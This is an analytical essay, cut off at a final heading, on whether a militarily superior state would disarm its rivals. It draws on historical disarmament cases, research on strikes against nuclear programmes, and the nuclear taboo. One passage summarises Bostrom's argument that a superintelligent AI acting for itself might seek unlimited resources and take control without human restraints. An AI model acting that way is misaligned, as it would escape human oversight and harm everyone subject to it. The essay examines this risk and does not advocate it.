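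The Soviet Union challenged the United States even while only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of using them. Stalin eventually lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted. His scientists kept working on the bomb throughout.

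American policy ended up close to an alternative that Russell had described in October 1945 as less desirable than world government but more realistic. Under this alternative, the United States would keep its bombs and protect any country that joined its alliance and agreed not to build bombs. The United States founded NATO with Canada and ten European countries in April 1949, although Britain still went on to build a bomb. The policy required neither Soviet consent nor a war, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb that August.

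## What have other dominant states done, and what became of the states they disarmed?

American restraint towards the Soviet Union and China may have been unusual. Many other powerful states disarmed weaker rivals, although usually after defeating them in war. Some of those rivals fared much better than others. Rome destroyed Carthage three years after taking its weapons, while Japan became one of the richest countries in the world under American protection.

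| Case | Gap in strength | What the stronger side demanded | Force | Did the disarmament last? | What became of the weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage, 149 BC | Very large | Hostages, then all weapons, then the city | Threats, then a siege | No, it rearmed almost at once | Rome destroyed it |
| Germany, 1919 | Large while the victors cooperated | A small army with no tanks, aircraft or submarines | A world war, then threats | Mostly, for about 15 years | It lost territory, rearmed and conquered much of Europe |
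| Japan, 1945 | Overwhelming | Complete disarmament | A world war and two atomic bombs | Partly, until the United States wanted it to rearm | A rich American ally |
| Iraq, 1981–2003 | Very large | An end to its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles | Air strikes and a war | Yes, after 1991 | The United States invaded it |
| Libya, 2003 | Very large | An end to its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | None at the time | Largely | NATO helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011 |
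| Ukraine, 1994 | Large | The Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory | None | Yes | Russia invaded it in 2014 and 2022 |
| Iran, since 2025 | Very large | Its enriched uranium and the means to make more | Air strikes and a blockade | It hasn't disarmed | The war was unresolved in December 2026 |

### Disarming a defeated enemy

Carthage had lost two wars to Rome, and the peace of 201 BC left it with ten warships and barred it from going to war without Roman permission. Fifty years later it broke that rule by fighting its neighbour Numidia, and Rome prepared to invade. The Carthaginians surrendered before Rome attacked. The Roman Senate promised to let them keep their freedom, laws and land if they handed over 300 children from leading families and obeyed the consuls, the two officials commanding the army.

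The consuls then told the Carthaginians to give up their weapons. Ancient historians report that they handed over about 200,000 sets of arms and 2,000 catapults, though these figures are probably exaggerated. Once the consuls had the weapons, they announced that Rome would demolish the city and that everyone in it had to move at least 15 kilometres from the sea. The Senate had promised the Carthaginians their land but hadn't mentioned the city.

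According to the historian Appian, the Roman Senate had secretly decided to destroy Carthage before it demanded the city's weapons. If so, the demand was the first stage of the attack. The disarmed Carthaginians still refused to leave their city, quickly made new weapons and held out until 146 BC. Rome sold the survivors, about 50,000 by Appian's count, into slavery.

The victors of the First World War wanted to weaken Germany without depopulating it. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Germany signed because the Allies threatened to resume the war. Allied inspectors supervised the destruction of many weapons, but the German army secretly trained pilots and tested tanks in the Soviet Union. The last inspectors left in 1927. Hitler announced a new air force and conscription in 1935, and a year later he sent troops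 into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. France probably could have driven them out but didn't try.

Germany had kept its factories, engineers and officers, so it could rearm quickly once nobody was willing to stop it. A single state with decisive superiority wouldn't have to hold a coalition together, as the Allies did. But it would still have to monitor its rivals for decades, and its later leaders might care less about keeping them disarmed than the leaders who first disarmed them.

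Japan is the most encouraging example for a country thinking about giving up its weapons. In July 1945 the Allies demanded complete disarmament, but promised to leave once Japan had a peaceful government and not to enslave or destroy its people. The United States largely kept these promises, and the occupation ended in 1952. But Japan disarmed only after a war that killed perhaps three million of its people, so disarmament wasn't an alternative to conquest.

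Japan also benefited from the Cold War. In July 1950, two weeks after the Korean War began, General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, told the Japanese government to create a force of 75,000 men. The United States wanted a strong Japan because it was worried about the Soviet Union and China. A state superior to every possible rival would need less help from the countries it had disarmed, and so would have less reason to treat them well.

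### Iraq gave up its weapons and the United States invaded anyway

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. People who favour striking nuclear programmes have often used the raid as their best example. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme in 1981 and that the attack caused it to start one.

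Before the raid, Iraq wanted Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later obtained another reactor, better suited to making plutonium and free from inspections, as Braut-Hegghammer explains in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. But the political effort behind this was weak. After the attack, Iraq worked in secret and with much more determination. It had to use a slower and more difficult method, and it wasted a lot of effort, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb.

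The raid took away Iraq's easiest route to a bomb, and France refused to help the programme afterwards, but the raid also gave Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to want a bomb. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got by 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone, so the claim that the attack backfired is plausible but hard to prove. But the attack did replace a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme that foreign governments knew little about. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some of Iraq's nuclear plants escaped damage in the American bombing of the 1991 Gulf War because American planners didn't know where they were or that they existed.

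Iraq disarmed because it lost the 1991 Gulf War. The United Nations made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors found and destroyed many weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed many others that year without keeping proper records, so it couldn't later prove they were gone.

The United States kept using force to support the inspections. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah uranium enrichment plant, partly to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. In December 1998 it and Britain bombed Iraq. The stated purpose was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes, but Fuhrmann notes that only one of the targets seems to have been related to nuclear weapons. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

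The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had apparently wanted Iran to think he might still have some.

Debs and Monteiro's model predicts roughly this mistake, in which a much stronger state attacks over a programme it only suspects. But better evidence might not have saved Saddam, because the dispute wasn't only about weapons. The American Congress had made his removal official policy in 1998.

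### Deals without a war

Libya and Ukraine both gave up their weapons through negotiation. In December 2003 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would end his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had been talking secretly with Britain and the United States since March, the month they invaded Iraq. The invasion and sanctions probably both influenced his decision. The American government credited the invasion, but Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when it mainly wanted to escape sanctions.

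Gaddafi gave up a nuclear weapons program that had not produced any weapons. Libya had bought equipment for enriching uranium from a Pakistani smuggling network but had never got it working on a useful scale. Libya handed the equipment over in return for an end to most sanctions and normal relations with the United States. The arrangement lasted about seven years, until 2011, when Gaddafi threatened to crush a rebellion and NATO began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

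NATO intervened for reasons unrelated to Libya's old nuclear programme, and Libya might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept trying. But Britain, France and the United States would have found it much harder to decide to attack a nuclear-armed Libya. North Korea publicly drew that conclusion within days of the first air strikes.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with many shorter-range ones. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Russia controlled the launch codes. Russia and the United States pressed Ukraine to hand the warheads over. Ukraine did so in exchange for reactor fuel, American aid and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum didn't oblige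 any of them to defend Ukraine if another broke that promise.

The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. In agreeing to disarm in 1994, Ukraine gave up a chance of having a deterrent later. To use the warheads, it would have had to replace the Russian controls and eventually the warheads themselves. It probably could have done this with enough time, but the work would have been expensive for a very poor country and might have provoked an attack in the 1990s. These obstacles complicate the view, often expressed, that Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and full-scale invasion in 2022 prove that disarming was a mistake.

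### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most recent test of whether a far stronger military can disarm a country from the air. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and missile forces. The United States joined on 21 June, hitting Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump announced a ceasefire two days later. Iran's missiles killed 28 people in Israel, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *What happened during the 2025 Israel-Iran war?* (2026).

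The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, and Trump said they had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. But Iran had also accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Going from 60% to the 90% used in weapons is a short technical step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and Western governments believed that most of this uranium had survived, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) of 27 February. Much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

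The American government wanted Iran to give up this uranium, and the two countries held talks on 27 February. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader. A week later Trump demanded "unconditional surrender", according to Geo News' *Timeline* (2026). A ceasefire on 8 April stopped the main fighting.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* goes through the steps needed to make a bomb and estimates what remains of each:

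| Part of the programme | What the strikes did | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 in operation | Nearly 4,000 that were not running, and possibly some at secret sites |
| Plants for preparing uranium for enrichment | Destroyed the only known ones | Existing stocks of partly processed uranium |
| Plant for turning uranium into metal | Destroyed the main one | Smaller laboratories, and the ability to rebuild fairly quickly |
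| Highly enriched uranium | Buried much of it | Most of the stockpile |
| Scientists | Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 | Many others whom they trained |

David Albright, an American expert who has followed Iran's nuclear programme for decades, called the campaign "very successful" in technical terms. In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), he estimated that before the strikes Iran could have built a bomb within months, and that it would now need at least a year, with much less certainty of success. But the Greek news site Newsbeast reported in May 2026 that American intelligence agencies thought the timeline hadn't changed much. The two views may be compatible if the 2025 strikes caused most of the delay and the 2026 strikes added little.

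Iran has also kept working on some of its sites. By July, satellite images showed activity at the Parchin military complex and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that the attackers hadn't hit, but no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

The strikes that did this damage also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in November 2026 it still couldn't verify where the highly enriched uranium was, or what had happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Iran argued that it didn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it. It also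 accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. These objections reflect the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections make a country easier to attack, and the bombing has made that problem worse.

In June 2026 Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely, according to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal 'over' and war back on?* (2026). The agreement collapsed within a month because of a dispute over shipping. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas before the war, and it thought the agreement let it manage traffic there. It attacked ships that used a route outside its control. In response, the United States bombed Iran, cancelled the permission to sell oil and restored its blockade of Iranian ports. Each side accused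 the other of breaking the agreement, according to WTOP News' *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (2026).

In November the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and the war resumed, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. By 5 December Iran had set seven conditions for reopening the strait, including compensation, an end to sanctions and guarantees against another attack. None included limits on its nuclear programme, according to World Israel News' *Iran sets seven demands to end war with US* (2026).

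Trump had said he no longer needed a deal because the blockade was enough. He also said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that oil still cost over 30% more than before the war.

Iran, with no nuclear weapons and a far weaker military than its attackers, has survived two bombing campaigns with most of its enriched uranium and some ability to hurt its enemies. That doesn't make the strikes a failure, since Iran is poorer, has lost most of its centrifuges and still has no bomb. But the United States and Israel have only delayed the nuclear programme, not disarmed the country, and they now know less about what is left.

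It is too early to say whether Iran will react as Iraq did after 1981. Hardliners called openly for a bomb after the 2026 attack, according to the Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*. Araghchi said in December that Iran's official policy hadn't changed but that people inside the country were debating it.

### What studies of attacks on nuclear programmes found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks and serious consideration of them were both more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original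 data and got the same figure for past fighting, which confirms the calculation but can't show whether the list of cases is complete.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. But these concerns do seem to have influenced some individual decisions. In the 1980s Indian leaders repeatedly considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta with Israeli help, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan before calling it off at the last minute. According to Fuhrmann, India held back partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007 Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily, but he expected "severe blowback" and declined, so Israel bombed it instead. Such concerns may matter a great deal in some decisions without producing a clear pattern across all of them.

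In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel did attack in 2025, but only after the two countries had first exchanged missiles in April 2024, so the attack still fits the theory behind the forecast. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had many sites, might have secret ones and had the experts to rebuild. The surviving uranium and the uncertainty over hidden equipment partly support this doubt.

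The same two researchers looked at what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did worse, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important facilities were. The peacetime result is based on only two strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

They also found that successful strikes came long before the target was close to having a bomb, when the attacker had the weakest legal case for using force. In a study of many countries, Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a nuclear weapons programme gives rivals a reason to settle old disputes, by force if necessary, before the programme is finished.

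Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike on a nuclear programme depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country partway along faces higher costs but also has a new reason to want a deterrent, so it might give up or press on. A country that can already make its own bomb material may speed up. The Belfer Center's 2011 brief put Iran in the last group. This is a hypothesis from a handful of cases, and Iran hadn't visibly built a bomb in the eighteen months after the first strikes. Still, the hypothesis suggests that a superior state would have to act early, before it could be sure it needed to.

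Researchers writing for Georgia Tech collected cases going back to the Second World War and concluded that killing scientists may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make the country want nuclear weapons more.

### Why these cases may mislead

Almost all the targets were weak, and no successful strike was against a country with nuclear weapons. Governments have occasionally thought about attacking one. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed by a long way. These cases are very weak evidence of what would happen if a state with a huge lead tried to disarm Russia.

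Attackers also choose their targets, which can bias the evidence in either direction. Israel struck Iraq and Syria when each had a single facility that mattered most, so the results probably make strikes look easier than they would be against a typical programme. But a country that others decide to bomb may already be unusually determined to get nuclear weapons, and if it keeps trying afterwards, researchers may wrongly attribute that determination to the strike. They can try to adjust for both biases, but not very well with 16 attacks.

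The historical record may omit the cases in which a threat worked best. If a government expects an attack and therefore never starts a weapons programme, there is nothing to bomb and perhaps no record of the decision. Suppose a dominant state presses 20 rivals to disarm. Sixteen give in quietly, and it has to fight the other four. If historians record all four wars but only a quarter of the quiet concessions, they will find four of each and conclude that the state used force half the time, when it used force in a fifth of cases.

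South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s quietly gave up nuclear weapons work under American pressure. Both depended on the United States for protection, so it could threaten to withdraw its help instead of threatening to attack. A superior state might have this kind of influence over many countries, but probably not over its main rival.

The record is also distorted because disarmed states that later came to harm are better remembered than those that didn't. Libya and Ukraine come up constantly in arguments about disarmament. Kazakhstan gave up more than a thousand Soviet nuclear warheads in the 1990s, with much the same assurances as Ukraine and a long border with Russia. Russia hasn't invaded it, and few people outside the field remember that it had them.

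## What would hold a superior state back?

A state that could disarm its rivals at little risk might still decide not to because its leaders are cautious, satisfied with what they have, or unwilling to kill. Most of the evidence about these motives comes from leaders who also had practical reasons to hold back, as American leaders did in the 1940s. This makes it hard to know how much the motives would matter on their own.

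### Why people rarely take everything they can

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive advantage might not use it to take over the world. One is that people usually value each extra bit of wealth or land less than what they already have. A state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much, even though the gamble would leave it with the same amount on average.

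This kind of caution gets weaker as the odds improve. Suppose a government thinks ten times its present territory would be only three times as good as what it has. It should risk everything if its chance of success is above one in three. If ten times the territory would be only 1% better, it would need to be about 99% sure of success. So a government would turn down a gamble that is very likely to succeed only if it were almost completely satisfied with what it has.

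Being satisfied also does less to stop a state from disarming its rivals than from conquering them. A contented government has a lot to lose and may fear that a rival will take it. If it thinks that the rival has a 10% chance of eventually destroying it, and that a disarming strike would remove that danger but carry a 5% chance of disaster, striking is the more cautious choice.

Bostrom also notes that people don't always try to get the best possible result. They may stop when things are good enough, act out a role they think suits them, or follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the consequences. A rule against surprise attacks applies whether the odds of success are 50% or 99%, so it might restrain a superior state more reliably than ordinary caution would. But leaders can reinterpret a rule when they badly want to break it, for example by calling a preventive war pre-emptive.

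Uncertainty about the aftermath may also discourage a superior state from disarming its rivals. Revolutions often overthrow a government and then fail to produce what their leaders promised. Officials who know this may hesitate to take an irreversible step that nobody has tried before. A government could be sure of destroying every enemy missile and still not know how its allies would react, or who would govern the enemy country a year later.

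The last of these reasons is that members of a group may not trust each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power from the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could push out the remaining fifteen. Everyone can see that they might be next, so everyone has a reason to keep the existing rules. This seems like a good argument about coups but a weaker one about foreign policy, because an elected government could disarm another country without taking power from any of its own citizens.

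Bostrom thought that none of these reasons need apply to a superintelligent AI acting on its own behalf. It might keep wanting more resources however many it had, and it might have no rules against taking them. It could also predict the results of its actions more accurately. If it were a single agent, it wouldn't have to worry about internal factions. This depends on how people build the AI, since they might manage to give it firm rules or modest goals. A human government that took advice from such a system would get the better predictions but keep its own goals and internal quarrels.

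The danger and destruction of war were a further reason for the United States not to attempt world conquest in the 1940s. Bostrom thinks a large enough lead could remove both. He imagines a country that could safely disarm all the others by pressing a button, without hurting anyone and with almost no damage. A first strike would then be "a lot more tempting", and he concludes that a future power with superintelligence is more likely to use its advantage than the United States was.

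### The nuclear taboo

Unless it has such a button, a state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival by force may have to use nuclear weapons itself. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that people have come to see any use of these weapons as unthinkable, and that this view has restrained leaders who had little reason to fear retaliation. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint is "the fact that we think of them as different from conventional weapons".

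The Korean War is one of Tannenwald's main examples. Many of Eisenhower's officials believed that atomic bombs could stop the Chinese army, but according to Tannenwald, he held back because of how people at home and abroad would react. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 article on research about why states haven't used nuclear weapons, quotes an American official who thought that even if atomic and conventional bombing had identical military results, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". The taboo can restrain a leader in this way even if he doesn't share the public's horror.

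Surveys suggest the public may be less horrified by nuclear use than Tannenwald thought. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked roughly 750 Americans about a fictional al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. When a nuclear strike and a conventional strike each had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, only about 19% preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, about 39% did, and at 45% about half did. So most people had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many would accept a nuclear strike for a better chance of success.

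Press and colleagues found that people who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that might later lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This fear would restrain a superior state less than it restrains states today, because if the state disarmed every other nuclear power at once, few countries could follow its example. It would still have to worry about rivals it failed to disarm and countries that built weapons later.

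The second major survey, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017), tried to recreate the choice President Truman faced in 1945. It gave several hundred Americans a scenario in which Iran responds to new sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier. The United States invades but gets stuck. It can then either march on Tehran, which would kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

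About 60% of people approved of the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Sagan told an audience that almost 60% still approved when it would kill 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Support fell when people were offered a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a religious figurehead, but about 40% still preferred the bombing. Older people, Republicans and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve (Stanford News, 2017).

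In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima. Approval may have fallen since then because many Americans stopped thinking of the war from the point of view of a country whose soldiers were dying in it, and not because a taboo developed, as people sometimes conclude. The survey suggests that their views could change back quickly in another war.

Later studies had more mixed results. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, surveys in Britain, France and Israel produced results similar to the American ones. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in 2020 with added questions about international law and found that norms against targeting civilians had a significant effect. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found in 2023 that Russians wouldn't support even a demonstration explosion in an uninhabited area, which suggests they objected to the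 weapon itself as well as to the deaths.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the American surveys use made-up scenarios without real political stakes. Their own experiment, conducted before the 2016 presidential election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. It's also unclear how much we can learn from the public's answers about the people who would make the decision. Reid Pauly studied American war games from 1958 to 1972 in which officials and other experts played the leaders. He found that the players worried about retaliation and looking like warmongers.

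The surveys are also a poor guide to whether the public would support disarming a rival in peacetime, though they are good evidence that it might not stop a president from using nuclear weapons during a war. In the Iran scenario, the enemy has attacked first, American soldiers are already dying, and the bomb would save 20,000 of them. A state that struck a peaceful rival would have none of these excuses. Even in the alarm of July 1950, few Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union.

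*NSC-68*, the secret American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind an attack on the Soviet Union even though many would doubt that it was just (quoted in Schwartz 2024). It expected such doubts to be more common in other countries, especially in Western Europe. Allied disapproval matters a lot to a state that needs foreign bases, soldiers or computer chips. But the larger a state's lead, the less it may need from its allies.

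### Whether democracies and their leaders will start wars

The taboo against nuclear weapons wouldn't stop a state from using conventional ones, but a norm against starting wars might. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Scott Silverstone argues that for several decades after 1945, American politicians and citizens saw preventive war as plain aggression and contrary to the country's character. He thinks this belief did a lot to stop the United States from attacking the Soviet Union and China as they grew stronger.

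He also argues that the norm later faded. The Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994, and the Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003 with little concern that preventive war might be wrong in principle. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, the second within days of talks, fit this pattern.

The targets had changed too. North Korea in 1994, Iraq and Iran were all much weaker than the Soviet Union, and none had a known ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the norm seemed strong only when war was dangerous, then perhaps officials were held back mostly by fear. Silverstone's best evidence against this is that officials made the moral argument in private as well as in public. But they usually made it together with military arguments against war, so it's hard to know what they would have done if the military arguments had favored war, as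 they would for a state with decisive superiority.

Rachel Whitlark puts more weight on individual leaders. *All Options on the Table* (2021) compares how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers responded to nuclear programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. Whitlark argues that two beliefs explain much of the variation: how dangerous the leader thinks it is for more countries to get nuclear weapons, and whether the leader thinks deterrence would work against the enemy in question. Leaders often form these beliefs before taking office.

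Leaders' beliefs can affect whether a state tries to disarm a rival. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, for example, considered the same Chinese nuclear programme within about a year of each other, but only Kennedy kept looking for a way to stop it. Kennedy died eleven months before China's test, so nobody knows whether he would have attacked. Beliefs also can't explain everything, since George W. Bush invaded Iraq but refused to bomb Syria's reactor four years later, when the war in Iraq was going badly.

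If Whitlark is right, one leader's restraint is weak evidence that the next will be restrained. Suppose each new leader of a superior state has a 10% chance of being willing to attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five leaders is willing is then 41%. A rival that has given up its weapons and a rival that keeps them and hopes to be left alone both have to worry about all five.

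### Military victory and political control

A leader who was willing to attack would still need to believe that the attack would work. Lalwani suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that a president might not trust an AI system to have found all of China's weapons, especially when acting on its findings might mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like but have only a vague idea of what losing a race for advanced AI would mean, so he expects them to give more weight to the danger of nuclear war.

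This doubt might fade if the AI had been right about everything else for several years. Leaders also sometimes act on intelligence that is wrong, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq. But that mistake could not have led to the destruction of American cities, so a president might reasonably require better evidence for a war against China than for one against Iraq.

Winter-Levy also argues that technological dominance doesn't automatically give a state political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars after many years of trying to impose its political preferences. The Taliban lost Kabul about five weeks after the American bombing began in 2001, but took it back in August 2021.

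These wars are better evidence against conquest than against disarmament. In both countries, the United States wanted a friendly government to survive, which required soldiers, police and officials who would keep working for that government. A state that only wanted to stop a rival from having missiles wouldn't need to win over the population. It could leave the existing government in charge and destroy any large weapons factory it found.

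How much control the state needs depends on which weapons it wants to remove. Missile factories are large and hard to move, but someone might be able to make a biological weapon in an ordinary laboratory. Preventing that could require watching a large part of the population, which is much closer to running the country. AI might do most of the watching, without the many informers and foreign soldiers that an occupation usually depends on. Vietnam and Afghanistan show that older kinds of superiority often failed to produce control, but they are weaker evidence about a state that could automate the work of an occupation.

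### What could make these restraints weaker

A nuclear strike with more precise weapons would kill fewer people. The warhead on an American Minuteman III missile has the power of about 300,000 tons of TNT and usually lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, the newer B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as a thousandth of that power and may land within five metres. The article cites an estimate by Lieber and Press that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield weapons.

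An attack on a whole arsenal would kill more people than an attack on silos alone, because silos are usually far from cities. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale estimates tens of thousands of deaths, which he says is well within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. That seems right about wars in general, but other nuclear targets, such as naval bases and command centres, can be close to large populations, and even a small nuclear weapon would do terrible damage in a city. Even if a successful attack killed few people, a failed one could kill millions.

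Whether precision would weaken the taboo depends on why people object to nuclear weapons. If they mainly object to killing civilians, a bomb that killed very few might seem acceptable. If they object to any nuclear explosion, as the Russian survey suggests, precision shouldn't make much difference. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes how supporters of precise weapons could also use the language of the humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons to argue that theirs are humane. Governments made a similar argument for assassination once drones could kill individuals at little risk to the attacker, defending "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians.

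A state with a large lead in AI might not need nuclear weapons to disarm its rivals. It could use conventional missiles, cyberattacks or small drones instead, and the nuclear taboo would then hardly apply. The norm against starting wars would still apply, although the public might not consider an attack that killed nobody a war.

Automation could also make leaders care less about losing their own people. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader points out that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the remaining 1% was enough to rebuild. The author replies that the lead needed to make an attack worthwhile depends on how much the attacker values what it could lose. A democracy would want to be almost certain of avoiding disaster, while an authoritarian government might accept heavier losses.

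In the previous examples, the stake was worth 100, attacking meant a loss of 20, and retaliation after a failed strike meant a further loss of 1,000. If not attacking is worth 0, a government that counts the full 1,000 should attack only if it is at least 93% sure of success. A government that counts its citizens' deaths only a tenth as heavily would treat the same retaliation as a loss of 100, and would need to be only 60% sure.

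Governments currently have practical reasons to protect their citizens, who work in factories, pay taxes and fight in the army. The essay warns that leaders could have fewer such reasons once machines do this work. It is more concerned about leaders taking greater risks in disputes over resources than about them deliberately starting a nuclear war. Leaders may still care about people for other reasons, and voters can remove leaders who don't, but only if voters keep their power after the state no longer needs their labour.

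With automated forces, a small group of leaders might also need fewer people to agree with them. The American president can already order a nuclear attack without asking Congress, but people still have to carry out the order, and officers can refuse one they believe is illegal. If automated forces obeyed the president directly, this check would disappear. The coordination problem that Bostrom described would also be smaller, because a smaller group would have fewer members who might betray it. Engineers could instead design military AI to refuse illegal orders, but only if the people in charge wanted this or a law required it.

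### Reluctance to kill and reluctance to coerce

Most of these restraints are against killing people or starting wars. They apply much less to threats, and a government that would never launch a surprise attack might be comfortable demanding that a rival disarm. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, without using force, to give up their nuclear weapons work, and few Americans objected. Pimpale points out in AI Frontiers that a state able to win almost any war would have enormous bargaining power even if it never used nuclear weapons.

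Reluctance to kill could lead a superior state to coerce its rivals into disarming, since a leader who wants to stop a rival from catching up but hates war will look for a way to do it without fighting. Coercion can still kill people, though often less visibly. Sanctions contributed to hunger and disease in Iraq in the 1990s, and a government that saw sanctions as the humane alternative to war could keep them in place for years.

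However, a threat works only if the rival thinks the state might carry it out. In the first bargaining example, which had no risk of retaliation, war was worth 60 to the leader, waiting was worth 45, and a deal in which the rival disarmed was worth 75. If moral objections lower the value of war to the leader by more than 15, the leader would rather wait than fight. A rival that knows this can refuse to disarm. If the rival isn't sure how strongly the leader objects, it might give in, so a leader with strong scruples has a reason to hide them.

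Less deadly weapons would make the threat more believable. Suppose new technology cut the leader's losses from fighting from 20 to 5, and the leader had no moral objection to the kind of attack it made possible. War would then be worth 75, far more than waiting and as much as the deal, so the leader would have little reason to offer the rival 25 for its weapons. With Bostrom's button, it could take the weapons and then decide what to leave the rival. A government that disliked killing but had no objection to coercion might press the button and believe it had avoided a war.

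Bostrom imagines a state that uses extremely effective propaganda to persuade most people in other countries to give up their weapons. He isn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection if the state meant to benefit everyone and replaced arms races with a fair world government. One possible objection is that people haven't freely agreed to disarm if the state could have persuaded them of almost anything. But a government that had ruled out killing and threats might find this objection easy to overlook.

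## Would rivals submit, or act before the lead became decisive?

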